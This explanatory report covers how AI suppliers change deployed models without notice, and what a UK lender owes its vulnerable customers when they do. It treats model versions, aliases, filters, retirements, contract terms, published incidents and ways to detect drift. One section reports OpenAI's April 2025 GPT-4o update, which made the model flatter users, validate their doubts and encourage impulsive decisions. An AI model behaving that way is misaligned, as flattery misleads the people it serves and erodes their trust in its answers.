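# Reasonable steps for a firm whose AI supplier changes the model without notice

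## How a supplier can change a model that a firm already uses

Many firms that use artificial intelligence pay for access to a model that another company, the supplier, trained and runs on its own computers. Such a firm, called the deployer, uses the model in its own business, for example to answer customers' questions or sort mail, and is responsible to its customers for the results. Because the model stays on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change it at any time, and the deployer may learn of the change beforehand, afterwards or not at all.

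A silent update is a change to a model, or to its settings, tools or data, that reaches a firm without prior notice. It may do no harm, or even improve the service, but it may also hurt customers or put the firm in breach of a rule. A regulator or court may then have to decide whether the firm, or the manager in charge, took reasonable steps.

The arrangement is common in UK finance. The Bank of England ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The survey found that third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as most material, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. It also found that only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of these third-party systems and 81% rely mainly on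 suppliers' safety assurances, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*. These percentages are rough because about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire and their answers were self-reported.

An invented UK lender receives 10,000 customer messages a month and uses a supplier's model to sort them. Of these, 1,000 come from vulnerable customers, whose illness, bereavement or other circumstances put them at greater risk of harm. For simplicity, each vulnerable customer sends one message. The model is meant to flag these messages so that trained staff read them first. When the lender approved the system, its staff checked a batch by hand and found that the model missed 4% of the vulnerable customers, which is 40 people a month. The lender recorded this result as a baseline for judging later performance.

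### Three routes to a model

The most direct way for the lender to use a model is through the supplier's application programming interface (API), a connection between the two companies' software. The lender's software sends the supplier each customer message, the name of a model and instructions such as "label this message as vulnerable or ordinary", and receives a label back. The lender chooses the model and writes the instructions, which is as much control as a deployer usually gets.

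A firm can also use a model through a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all host models that other companies developed, so the lender now depends on two companies. According to *Model configuration*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, customers specify a model by its model name on Anthropic's own API, a "deployment name" on Microsoft's service and a "version name" on Google's. A deployment is the customer's own configured connection to a model, and the model version it uses can change. Microsoft offers three upgrade policies in the documentation for Foundry, its model-hosting service. The customer can let the deployment move to each new default version, let it move only when the current version retires, or opt out of automatic upgrades. If the customer opts out, the deployment stops working on the day the old version retires. Customers don't have this choice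 for models still in preview, because Microsoft upgrades all of those deployments itself, and it advises against using preview models in production.

On the third route, the lender buys a finished application, perhaps a complaints-handling package, whose maker chose the model and can choose another. The lender may not know which version it depends on. A customer of Replit, a platform for building software, asked in a post on the company's forum, *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, whether Replit's built-in connection used a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o or a name that could later refer to a different version. OpenAI was about to withdraw the model, and the customer could not plan the project without an answer.

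These routes can be combined, since the maker of an application may itself rent the model through a cloud company. Any company in the chain may fail to pass on a change notice, the supplier's message that something in the service has changed. Microsoft, for example, emails notice of upcoming retirements to the subscription's owners and contributors. If the subscription belongs to the application's maker, the email goes to the maker, and the lender hears only what the maker passes on.

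### What can change, and what a pinned version fixes

A pinned version is a model version, often with a date in its name, that the deployer selects by name and that the supplier says will stay the same. An alias is a more general name that the supplier can point to a new version at any time. For example, OpenAI moved the alias "chat-latest" to a new model on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*, a running list of changes to its API. Software that requested "chat-latest" throughout those five months ran on at least four different models without any change to its own code. OpenAI recommends using other models for production instead.

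It is hard to tell an alias from a pinned version by its name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists "claude-sonnet-4-5" as an alias for the most recent dated version, but the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" as a pinned version. Anthropic calls the confusion a common misconception. In Google Cloud's list of automatically updated aliases, "gemini-2.0-flash" points to "gemini-2.0-flash-001", but "gemini-2.5-pro" appears as both the alias and the stable version it points to. A firm therefore has to look up the name and record what it found and when.

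Even a true pin covers only part of what produces an answer.

| Part of the service | What it does | Does a pinned version fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn a message into an answer | Yes |
| Hidden instructions and default settings | Text that the supplier or application maker places ahead of the customer's message; how long the model reasons | Not in a bought application, where the maker controls them |
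| Safety filters | Separate programs that block or flag risky content | No |
| Routing | Sends each request to a particular machine or model | No, apart from the choice of model |
| Serving software | Runs the weights on the chips and picks each word of the answer | No |
| Connected tools | Search, calculators and other programs that the model can call | No |
| Looked-up data | Documents or web pages that the model reads before answering | No |

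Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it can change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rule for picking each next word). It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, and tells customers that such an update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. But "minor" must be an average over many uses, and a change that is minor on average could still matter for the lender's one use. Faults in this layer can also have larger effects. InfoQ (2025) described three infrastructure bugs, in places such as the routing logic, that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

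Fixing a bug in a model can disrupt a firm that uses it as much as introducing one. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed a bug in how they processed images, without changing the model names. If the lender had used one of them to read scanned letters and recorded its baseline on 23 September, the baseline would have reflected the effects of the bug. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their tests, but a firm that relied on that notice would have learned of the fix only after it was live.

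Suppliers can update content filters separately from models. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* records that in 2024 the company introduced a new default filter, which applied automatically to new deployments but not to existing ones. A firm that opened a second deployment of the same model could therefore have run that model under two different filters. Some checks can also interrupt a task in progress. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors supported agent tasks for signs of misaligned behaviour and can stop a conversation for review.

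Hidden instructions matter most to the buyer of a finished application. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to its coding product, Claude Code, telling the model to keep answers short. One of Anthropic's later tests showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line after four days, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected because the instruction was part of the product, so pinning the model would not have helped Claude Code users.

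A supplier can change the tools and data a model uses just as quietly. In October 2026 OpenAI added skills for making spreadsheets and presentations to the computing environments it hosts for customers' agents. In November it released healthcare configurations in which the model uses a special index of medical sources when it searches the web. Whoever maintains such an index can alter the model's answers by adding or dropping a source, without changing the weights.

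### How the lender loses forty customers

Suppose an unannounced update raises the share of vulnerable customers that the lender's model misses from 4% to 8%, or from 40 to 80 people a month. Their messages go into the ordinary queue, so someone who has written about a bereavement may get a standard reminder about a late payment.

This could have happened in at least two ways. In the first, the lender used an alias, and the supplier pointed it to a model with new weights that is better overall. Suppose the old model wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,000 ordinary messages, or 450, and the new one wrongly flags 4%, or 360. Total errors fall from 490 to 440 and accuracy rises from 95.1% to 95.6%, even though misses among vulnerable customers double from 40 to 80. The supplier could release the new model in good faith as an improvement, and a lender that tracked only overall accuracy would also see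 it as one.

In the other case, the lender had pinned its model version and the weights did not change. The supplier tightened a safety filter, which now blocks messages that mention self-harm, and forty vulnerable customers a month send such messages. The filter returns an error instead of the label the model used to return, and the lender's own software treats unlabelled messages as ordinary. The pin did not cover the filter, but the lender chose to let unlabelled messages through. The amount of harm is the same in both cases, but a regulator or court would look at quite different conduct.

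### Four legal questions

The law divides the question of who is to blame into parts, and the lender can do well on one part and badly on another.

The regulator decides whether the firm broke a rule, and much depends on how the rule is worded. Some rules require a specific result. Under the FCA's complaints rules, a firm has eight weeks from receiving a complaint to send either its final response or a written explanation of why it cannot yet give one. If one of the 40 missed messages was a complaint and it sat in the wrong queue for nine weeks, the firm is in breach, however carefully it tested the model and whoever caused the delay. Other rules include a standard of reasonableness. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the FCA judges it by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm in its position. Evidence of good oversight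 is therefore directly relevant to whether the lender broke such a rule.

A senior manager is a person with regulatory responsibility for a defined part of a financial firm. The test of whether the manager took reasonable steps is roughly whether they did what one could expect a person in that post to do to prevent or stop the breach, though the statutory wording matters a good deal. In the case of the late complaint, the firm has broken the rule, and no oversight record, meaning the dated documents that show what it knew, decided, tested and did, will undo that. A manager who ordered regular tests, read the results and acted on them may still have met the test. Good oversight can thus protect the manager but leave the firm liable, though it may help the firm when the regulator sets the penalty. This is arguably hard on a firm that could not see inside its supplier's system, but the customer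 was in a worse position, having chosen neither the model nor the supplier.

In a negligence case, usually brought by someone who suffered harm, the court considers whether the firm took the care that a reasonable firm would take to avoid foreseeable harm to others. The lender will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since suppliers openly warn their customers about changes. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells customers to expect changes in behaviour between versions, and recommends that they both pin a version and run their own evaluations. A lender that did neither would struggle to call the change a surprise, and one that pinned a version but never tested it would have followed only half of its supplier's advice.

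The supplier's obligations depend on the wording of the contract. If the contract allows the supplier to change its filters without notice, the supplier may not be in breach, and the lender bears the loss. A lender that bought an application will normally have a contract with the application's maker but not with the model's developer. If the supplier is in breach, the lender can claim money from it, but the lender has still answered the complaint late.

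### Binding rules and supervisory guidance

The FCA makes binding rules under powers that Parliament gave it, and it can fine a firm that breaks one. It also issues guidance, in which it explains how it reads its rules or describes ways of meeting them. A firm may depart from guidance without breaching a rule, as long as it satisfies the rule some other way. The FCA's Handbook marks rules with an R and guidance with a G.

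Most of the binding rules for the lender are older than the technology. The Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026, leaves the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). The law firm still expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, collects non-binding examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and from the schemes in which firms try out AI with the regulator's support.

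A firm can still lose an argument because of a published example of good practice. When the FCA asks what steps a manager could reasonably be expected to take, or a judge asks what a careful firm would have done, published examples are evidence of what people in the trade knew at the time. Suppose the regulator had described a simple monthly check as good practice in October, and the lender's manager had still not considered it when the filter changed in December. The manager would need a reason. If the filter had changed in September, the same publication would count for much less, because the manager could not have read it. The publication makes no difference to the overdue complaint in either case, because the rule required a letter within eight weeks and that time had run out.

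## What AI suppliers promise about versions, and the incidents that tested it

A lender whose supplier changes a model will have to explain what it knew beforehand, which depends largely on what the supplier had published. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish how they retire old model versions and warn customers. They are less definite about smaller changes to a version that stays in service, and the best-known failures of the past two years involved such changes.

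### Notice before a version goes

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, meaning one it considers ready for ordinary business use. It gives at least three months for specialised variants, such as its coding models, and the notice for previews can be as short as two weeks. It may give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Microsoft sets a generally available model's retirement date on launch day, usually 18 months ahead, and emails customers at least 60 days before retirement. Google tells users of its Gemini API that stable models "usually don't change", and promises at least two weeks' notice before it withdraws a preview.

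| Supplier | What should stay the same under a stable name | Notice before retirement | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The dated model version | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for some previews | They fail |
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration | 60 days | They fail |
| Google, Gemini API | The model, "usually" | In 2026, anything from 103 days to no logged warning | Some fail; others go to a newer model |
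| Microsoft | Weights and API | Date set at launch, then an email at least 60 days ahead; 30 days for previews | They fail or go to a newer model, depending on the type of deployment and the customer's settings |

Anthropic now normally gives only the minimum notice. It announced retirements on five dates in 2026 and gave 60 to 62 days each time, whereas in June 2025 it had given users of Claude Opus 3 more than six months. OpenAI gave GPT-5 users six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would stop on 14 January 2027, three months later. Neither is a preview, and OpenAI's list includes no reason. A lender that had planned around the published six-month minimum would have had half the time it expected to choose a replacement, test it and get it approved.

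Suppliers give less notice when they change the model behind an alias. Google promises an email two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" name, and Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. Two weeks may be enough for a firm with a test ready to run, but probably not for one that has to design the test first. The new model may also be a preview. On 21 January 2026 Google pointed both of its main "latest" aliases at preview models, so a firm could be running a preview in production without having chosen to.

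Someone at the firm also has to receive the notice. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model. Anthropic emails those who use its own API, but tells customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves rather than wait for an email. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, an OpenAI customer, ShaggyBeats, complained of a move to a more expensive model without warning, and added that the company's emails went to a promotions folder anyway. To avoid depending on one person's inbox, a firm can have its software request OpenAI's model list, which includes shutdown dates, and can get Microsoft's alerts by text message. Firms need to read Microsoft's labels carefully, because its documentation uses "deprecated" for a model that still works, while its API uses the word for one that is gone.

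Suppliers retire testing tools as well as models. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would close its evaluation dashboard, where customers could store and run tests. If the dashboard had held the lender's only regression test, the fixed set of cases it reruns to look for changes, the lender would have had to move the test or lose it.

### When a stable name leads to a different model

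When a retired version stops working, the problem is obvious and somebody will normally deal with it that day. Google has increasingly kept the old name working instead and sent its requests to a different model.

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, 56 days later, it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google's changelog has no earlier entry about either change, though the company may have emailed customers. That summer, Google had used "gemini-3.5-flash" as its example of a stable name, the kind it recommended for most production software. A lender that followed this advice and used that name would have been switched to a new model in October without changing its own code.

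Later changes came with some warning. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of Google's announcements, shows that on 2 November Google gave users 29 days' notice that it would send Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Only 45 days earlier, it had said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would continue until further notice. On 1 December it gave users 14 days' notice of a similar move from Gemini 4 Argon, then seven weeks old, to Gemini 4 Carbon.

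Google says that Argon and Carbon accept requests in the same format, so customers' software will keep working. It also warns that Carbon can spend longer reasoning about complex tasks, and advises customers to check their time limits. If the lender's software stops waiting after ten seconds and puts unlabelled messages in the ordinary queue, a slower model could lead the lender to miss vulnerable customers, even if every label the model eventually produced was right.

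Google's approach has some merit. If a hospital's booking system or a lender's message sorter stopped because an email went missing, people would suffer, and a newer model will often do the job at least as well. But the customer learns much less from a change that works than from an error message. Letting customers choose between an automatic upgrade and a stop, as Microsoft does for its standard deployments, would be safer. The lender could then choose the stop, provided its software sent unlabelled messages to trained staff.

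A supplier can also restrict access to an old model before retiring it, which matters to a firm that wants to investigate a change. In September 2026 Google restricted its 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. A developer whose new project hit the same kind of restriction complained in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* that Google's lifecycle page still listed the model as available. Microsoft closes older versions to any subscription that has not already deployed them, even if another subscription at the same company has. If the lender's compliance team opened a new account to compare the old model with the new one, it might find the old one unavailable.

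### The same model through different sellers

A model's lifetime depends on who sells access to it. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on its standard service on 31 March 2026 and upgraded deployments to GPT-5.1. OpenAI is keeping the same version on its own API until January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Two lenders that approved the same model through different suppliers could therefore get different replacements at different times. Retirement information also differs between Google's two services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked why one Google page gave no shutdown date for the model while another gave 20 October 2026.

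Intermediaries may give customers less notice than they receive, or set their own timetable. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to models, gives customers 14 days' notice before it removes a model from its platform. Seven days before the removal, it takes the model off its control panel, although software can still call the model.

Buyers of a finished application usually get whatever its maker decides to offer. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, lets users choose among several companies' models. According to AInauten News' *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which republished GitHub's notice on 2 July, GitHub planned to drop both models from Copilot on 31 July. Google kept serving Gemini 2.5 Pro to its own API customers until 1 December. The lender's complaints-handling package may not come with a list of models or a retirement date, both of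 which Copilot users had.

In late January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but customers who used dated versions through the API kept them for another eleven months. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* warns ChatGPT users that even subtle changes in how a model responds may affect their work. The warning is fair, but a firm that builds a regulated process on such a product has accepted considerable change in advance.

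### What a contract adds

Most of these notice periods appear in technical documentation, which a supplier can edit. The contract determines whether they bind the supplier, so a firm should check it before relying on them. Google, for example, notes that the discontinuation clause in its cloud terms covers only listed features and services.

A customer may recover very little even for a clear breach. The standard business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft published in 2025 broadly limited liability to the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, and they excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. The best-known exception, the suppliers' promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims, would not help a lender whose model missed a bereaved customer. An uptime guarantee would not help either, because it covers whether the service is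 available, not whether its labels are correct.

Such a cap could be very low for the invented lender. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Suppose each message and its instructions come to 500 tokens, and the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and answer. At the prices Releasebot lists for Gemini 4 Neon, $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, 10,000 messages a month would cost $15 for input and $30 for output. The total would be $45 a month, or $540 a year. If a change went unnoticed for a year and the model missed 40 more vulnerable customers each month, a cap of one year's fees would come to little more than a dollar for each of them.

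The lender should therefore care more about clauses that entitle it to information than about those that entitle it to money. A useful clause would require the supplier to give 30 days' notice before changing the model, its hidden instructions, its filters or the sources it consults. The supplier would have to keep the old configuration available during that period so that the lender could run the old and new versions on the same messages. If the supplier had to make a change immediately, it would have one working day to report what it had changed and exactly when. The lender would also want the right to leave without penalty if its tests showed a material decline.

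Public buyers have written some terms of this kind. In March 2025, a group of public buyers working with the European Commission updated its model contract clauses for AI, which have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover areas such as risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, but leave the buyer to fill in many of the details. In April 2025, the White House budget office advised federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to have vendors notify them before adding new AI features to a product already under contract. A private lender can use this wording in its own contracts. Regulators also require banks to include particular terms in some supplier contracts.

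A small lender buying through a website will probably have to accept the standard terms. It has more room to negotiate with the maker of a complaints-handling package, for whom it may be a valuable customer, but the maker can't promise more notice than its own supplier gives. A maker that built its product on Gemini 4 Argon had 14 days' warning from Google, so it could not have offered the lender 30 days on the old model. It could have agreed to forward Google's notice the same day.

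### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

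OpenAI explained the episode on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

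The update passed OpenAI's internal tests because none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. It also did well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released it. The lender could make the same mistake with its overall accuracy figure, which can rise while the results for vulnerable customers get worse. Until someone has tested for the particular problem, a complaint from the member of staff who reads the messages may be better evidence than the monthly average.

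The effect on a business customer depended on which product it used and which model name it requested. A customer service team that drafted replies in ChatGPT got the flattering model, but software that requested a dated version of GPT-4o through the API did not. OpenAI also offered an API alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", for whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time, so anyone who chose it had agreed to follow ChatGPT's changes. OpenAI had made much the same distinction two years earlier. Willison (2023) recorded that Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI answered complaints about falling quality by saying, "The API does not just change without us telling you." Willison noticed at the time that Kilpatrick had not mentioned ChatGPT.

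OpenAI had not announced the April update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes included too little detail about what had changed. It promised to announce ChatGPT updates even if they seemed subtle, to explain known limitations, and to treat problems with the model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

Its record since then is mixed. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, then restored it for paying users within days. In September it began testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, one message at a time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the system in a public statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), and said that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. But the statement came after testing had begun, and The Decoder reported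 that users had already identified a separate safety model and that even harmless personal messages could trigger the switch. OpenAI may well have been right to handle distress with more care, but a firm whose staff used ChatGPT to assess messages about bereavement would have seen the change first in the cases that mattered most to it.

By early 2026 OpenAI was announcing at least some changes of tone. That February its release notes listed an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, that was meant to make answers more measured and put important information first, but the model's name did not change. Such notice is better than none, but the lender cannot tell from a description such as "more measured" whether the model will still flag a curt message from someone in trouble.

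### Three faults beneath a pinned version

Pinning a model version protected API customers from OpenAI's update because the change was in the model. Pinning did not protect Anthropic's customers in August and September 2025, when faults in the systems that ran its models made their answers worse. Anthropic described the faults on 17 September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic spread work among its servers made the problem far worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server once was likely to reach the same kind of server again. About 30% of the people who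 used Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message.

Two more faults began on 25 August. The first was a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally made the model choose words that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The second began when a change to the code that selects each next word exposed a bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips. That bug could make the system overlook the most likely word. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to two other models.

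Pinned versions were affected. A customer could request the full dated name, "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", and receive an answer from the right weights on the wrong server. The effect again depended on the seller. At its peak, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, while on Google Cloud it affected fewer than one request in 250,000. The two later faults did not affect either platform.

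Anthropic began to fix the routing fault on 4 September, a month after the fault started. The company gave several reasons for the delay. Its own evaluations did not show the decline users were describing, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong. Three faults were causing different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints looked random and inconsistent. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on the systems customers use.

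A deployer can see much less than the supplier. At the initial rate, about 80 of the lender's 10,000 monthly messages would have gone to the wrong servers, including 8 from vulnerable customers, and most of the answers might still have been right. If Anthropic needed a month to find the fault, even with full access to its own machines, it would be harsh to blame the lender for missing it. But by the end of August a much larger share of requests was going to the wrong servers, and a lender that ran no tests would have missed that too.

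### Later complaints, proven and unproven

Three changes to Claude Code were behind a longer run of complaints. The last was the instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added in April 2026 and removed four days later. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users found the waits too long. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers. On 26 March, to save computation, it set Claude Code to discard its earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made this happen at every later step, so Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and published its account of all three changes on 23 April, seven weeks after the first.

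These problems affected firms that bought the finished product but not API customers. Two of the three causes were deliberate choices by the maker about speed and length, which makers routinely adjust. A contract clause that required notice only when the "model" changed would not have covered any of the three causes.

Other complaints remain unproven. In the 2026 forum post *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Became Dramatically Worse*, rossanodr alleged that a stable Google model became almost unusable for a legal-drafting product overnight, after Google released its successor. The developer accused Google of pushing customers towards more expensive models. When a reply asked for examples, the developer could offer only sanitised ones, because the full requests contained privileged legal material. This is weak evidence that Google changed anything, since a firm's own software or customers can also change.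 It does show why a lender needs test messages that it can lawfully share, because letters from vulnerable customers would be hard to send to a supplier and even harder to post on a forum.

Some problems are over before anyone can investigate them. Users in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported that requests to the model had begun to fail before its listed shutdown date, with a message that it was no longer available. The model soon worked again, and one user guessed that Google had disabled the wrong one. A lapse like this might affect only a few dozen of the lender's messages, and to find them the lender would have to know when the failure occurred.

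### Changing first and telling customers afterwards

Suppliers have legitimate reasons for making some changes without warning. If someone discovers a way to make a model reveal other people's data, or to get past a safeguard against self-harm, two weeks' notice would leave customers exposed for that time and might tell attackers where to look. OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety and compliance, and Microsoft does so for compliance and security. Few deployers would want them to give up that flexibility. Rapid updates can also cause harm, as CrowdStrike's faulty security update showed in July 2024. That risk is a reason to test an urgent fix and release it in stages, but perhaps not to delay it for two weeks.

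Secrecy is harder to defend after the fix, because attackers can find out by trying it that the new filter blocks them. A supplier can tell customers that it changed the self-harm filter at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, and that some harmless messages may now fail, without publishing the attack that prompted the change.

The cost argument is strongest for retirements, because every old version occupies chips that could run a newer one. Anthropic gives capacity for new releases as its reason for retiring models. Microsoft also has a reasonable case for naming a replacement only 90 to 120 days ahead, because a model chosen much earlier might no longer be the best available. These are good reasons for not keeping every version forever, but they have little bearing on whether to email customers. An email costs almost nothing once the supplier knows which customers use which model, and the suppliers that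 email active users already know that.

A better objection is that there would be too many notices. A large supplier adjusts its servers and software constantly, nearly always with no effect a customer could see. If the lender received fifty messages a week, its staff would stop reading them and miss the important one. Even the public announcements are a lot to follow. Between 2 November and 3 December 2026, Google's Gemini API notes, as copied by Releasebot, had entries on 13 days. Entries on only four of those days announced that requests for an existing model would go to another one. The others were mostly about new products and features.

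Someone has to decide which changes are small, and suppliers have misjudged this in the cases that mattered. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle. Anthropic considered its August load-balancing change routine, but it helped raise the share of misrouted requests from 0.8% to 16%. I think it would be sensible for a supplier to keep a dated log of every change to routing, filters and serving software, which customers would consult only when their own results changed. The supplier could then send emails only about changes it had reason to think would alter answers.

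This would not have warned anyone about Anthropic's bugs, since a company can't announce a fault it hasn't found, but it would have given customers a date to compare with their own results. If the lender's tests had worsened around 29 August and the log had shown a load-balancing change that day, the lender could have asked about that change instead of reporting only that the model seemed worse. How reliably a firm can detect such a shift in its own results is a separate and partly statistical problem.

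When a supplier reports a change only after making it, the length of the delay makes a large difference. In the lender's case, the unannounced update causes 40 extra misses a month, or about four every three days. If the supplier reports the change after one working day, one or two more people have gone into the wrong queue. If it takes 43 days, the time between the start of Anthropic's routing fault and its public explanation, about 57 have. Advance notice could have prevented all of these errors if the lender had used the time to test, but prompt notice afterwards would prevent most of them and require much less of the supplier.

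A notice with an exact start time also lets the lender repair some of the harm. If it arrives four days after the change, the lender has about 1,300 messages to recheck. Staff could read those in a few days and phone the handful of people the model missed. If the notice says only that quality "may have varied in recent weeks", staff have several thousand messages to recheck and no clear place to begin.

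## Whether a firm can detect a change it was not told about

A lender that gets no notice can still detect a change from the model's answers, and researchers have found ways to do so for a few dollars a year or less. Finding out whether the change hurts vulnerable customers takes more work, because staff must first label several hundred messages by hand. Both the low cost of detection and the extra work of checking for harm affect what a regulator or court can reasonably expect of the lender.

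### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same eight tasks. OpenAI offered both versions openly through its API, so the researchers already knew that the models differed and were measuring by how much. GPT-4's results changed a lot in three months, and some of them improved.

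| Task for GPT-4 | Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, a puzzle about sums of squared digits | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writing short programs | Ran as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that need several sources | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
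| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5's results often moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4's. Its accuracy on prime numbers, for example, rose from 49.6% to 76.2% while GPT-4's fell. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was improving.

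The programming result is the most useful for a deployer. In June GPT-4 began to put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. When the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. The model had become better at programming, but any software that ran its answers directly would have broken.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from months of expensive initial training, which the developer doesn't repeat, while cheaper later training regularly changes how it behaves. They also found a flaw in the study's test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all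 of them prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 non-prime numbers and concluded that GPT-4 had nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers to their test, and accuracy still fell, as the table shows. The two results are probably compatible, because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all non-primes. More than half of non-primes are even, and GPT-4 could recognise easy cases like these in March. Its June score of 51.1% is about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time on a test split evenly between primes and non-primes.

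The lender could make the mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor found. If all its test messages came from vulnerable customers, a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score, but would then send the trained staff 9,000 ordinary messages a month. The test therefore needs ordinary messages too. The difference between ability and behaviour matters less here because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, a change in behaviour can break software built on the model even if better instructions would restore the old results.

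### Comparing two batches of answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one changed answer is weak evidence of a changed model. Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. A useful test has to look for differences larger than this ordinary variation.

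Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only the text of the answers. The lender could use it as follows:

1. When it approves the system, it sends 25 fixed prompts ten times each and saves the 250 answers.
2. Later, it sends the same prompts and collects another 250.
3. It compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character.
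4. It calculates a distance: the average similarity within the first batch, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the batches. If nothing has changed, this should be close to zero.
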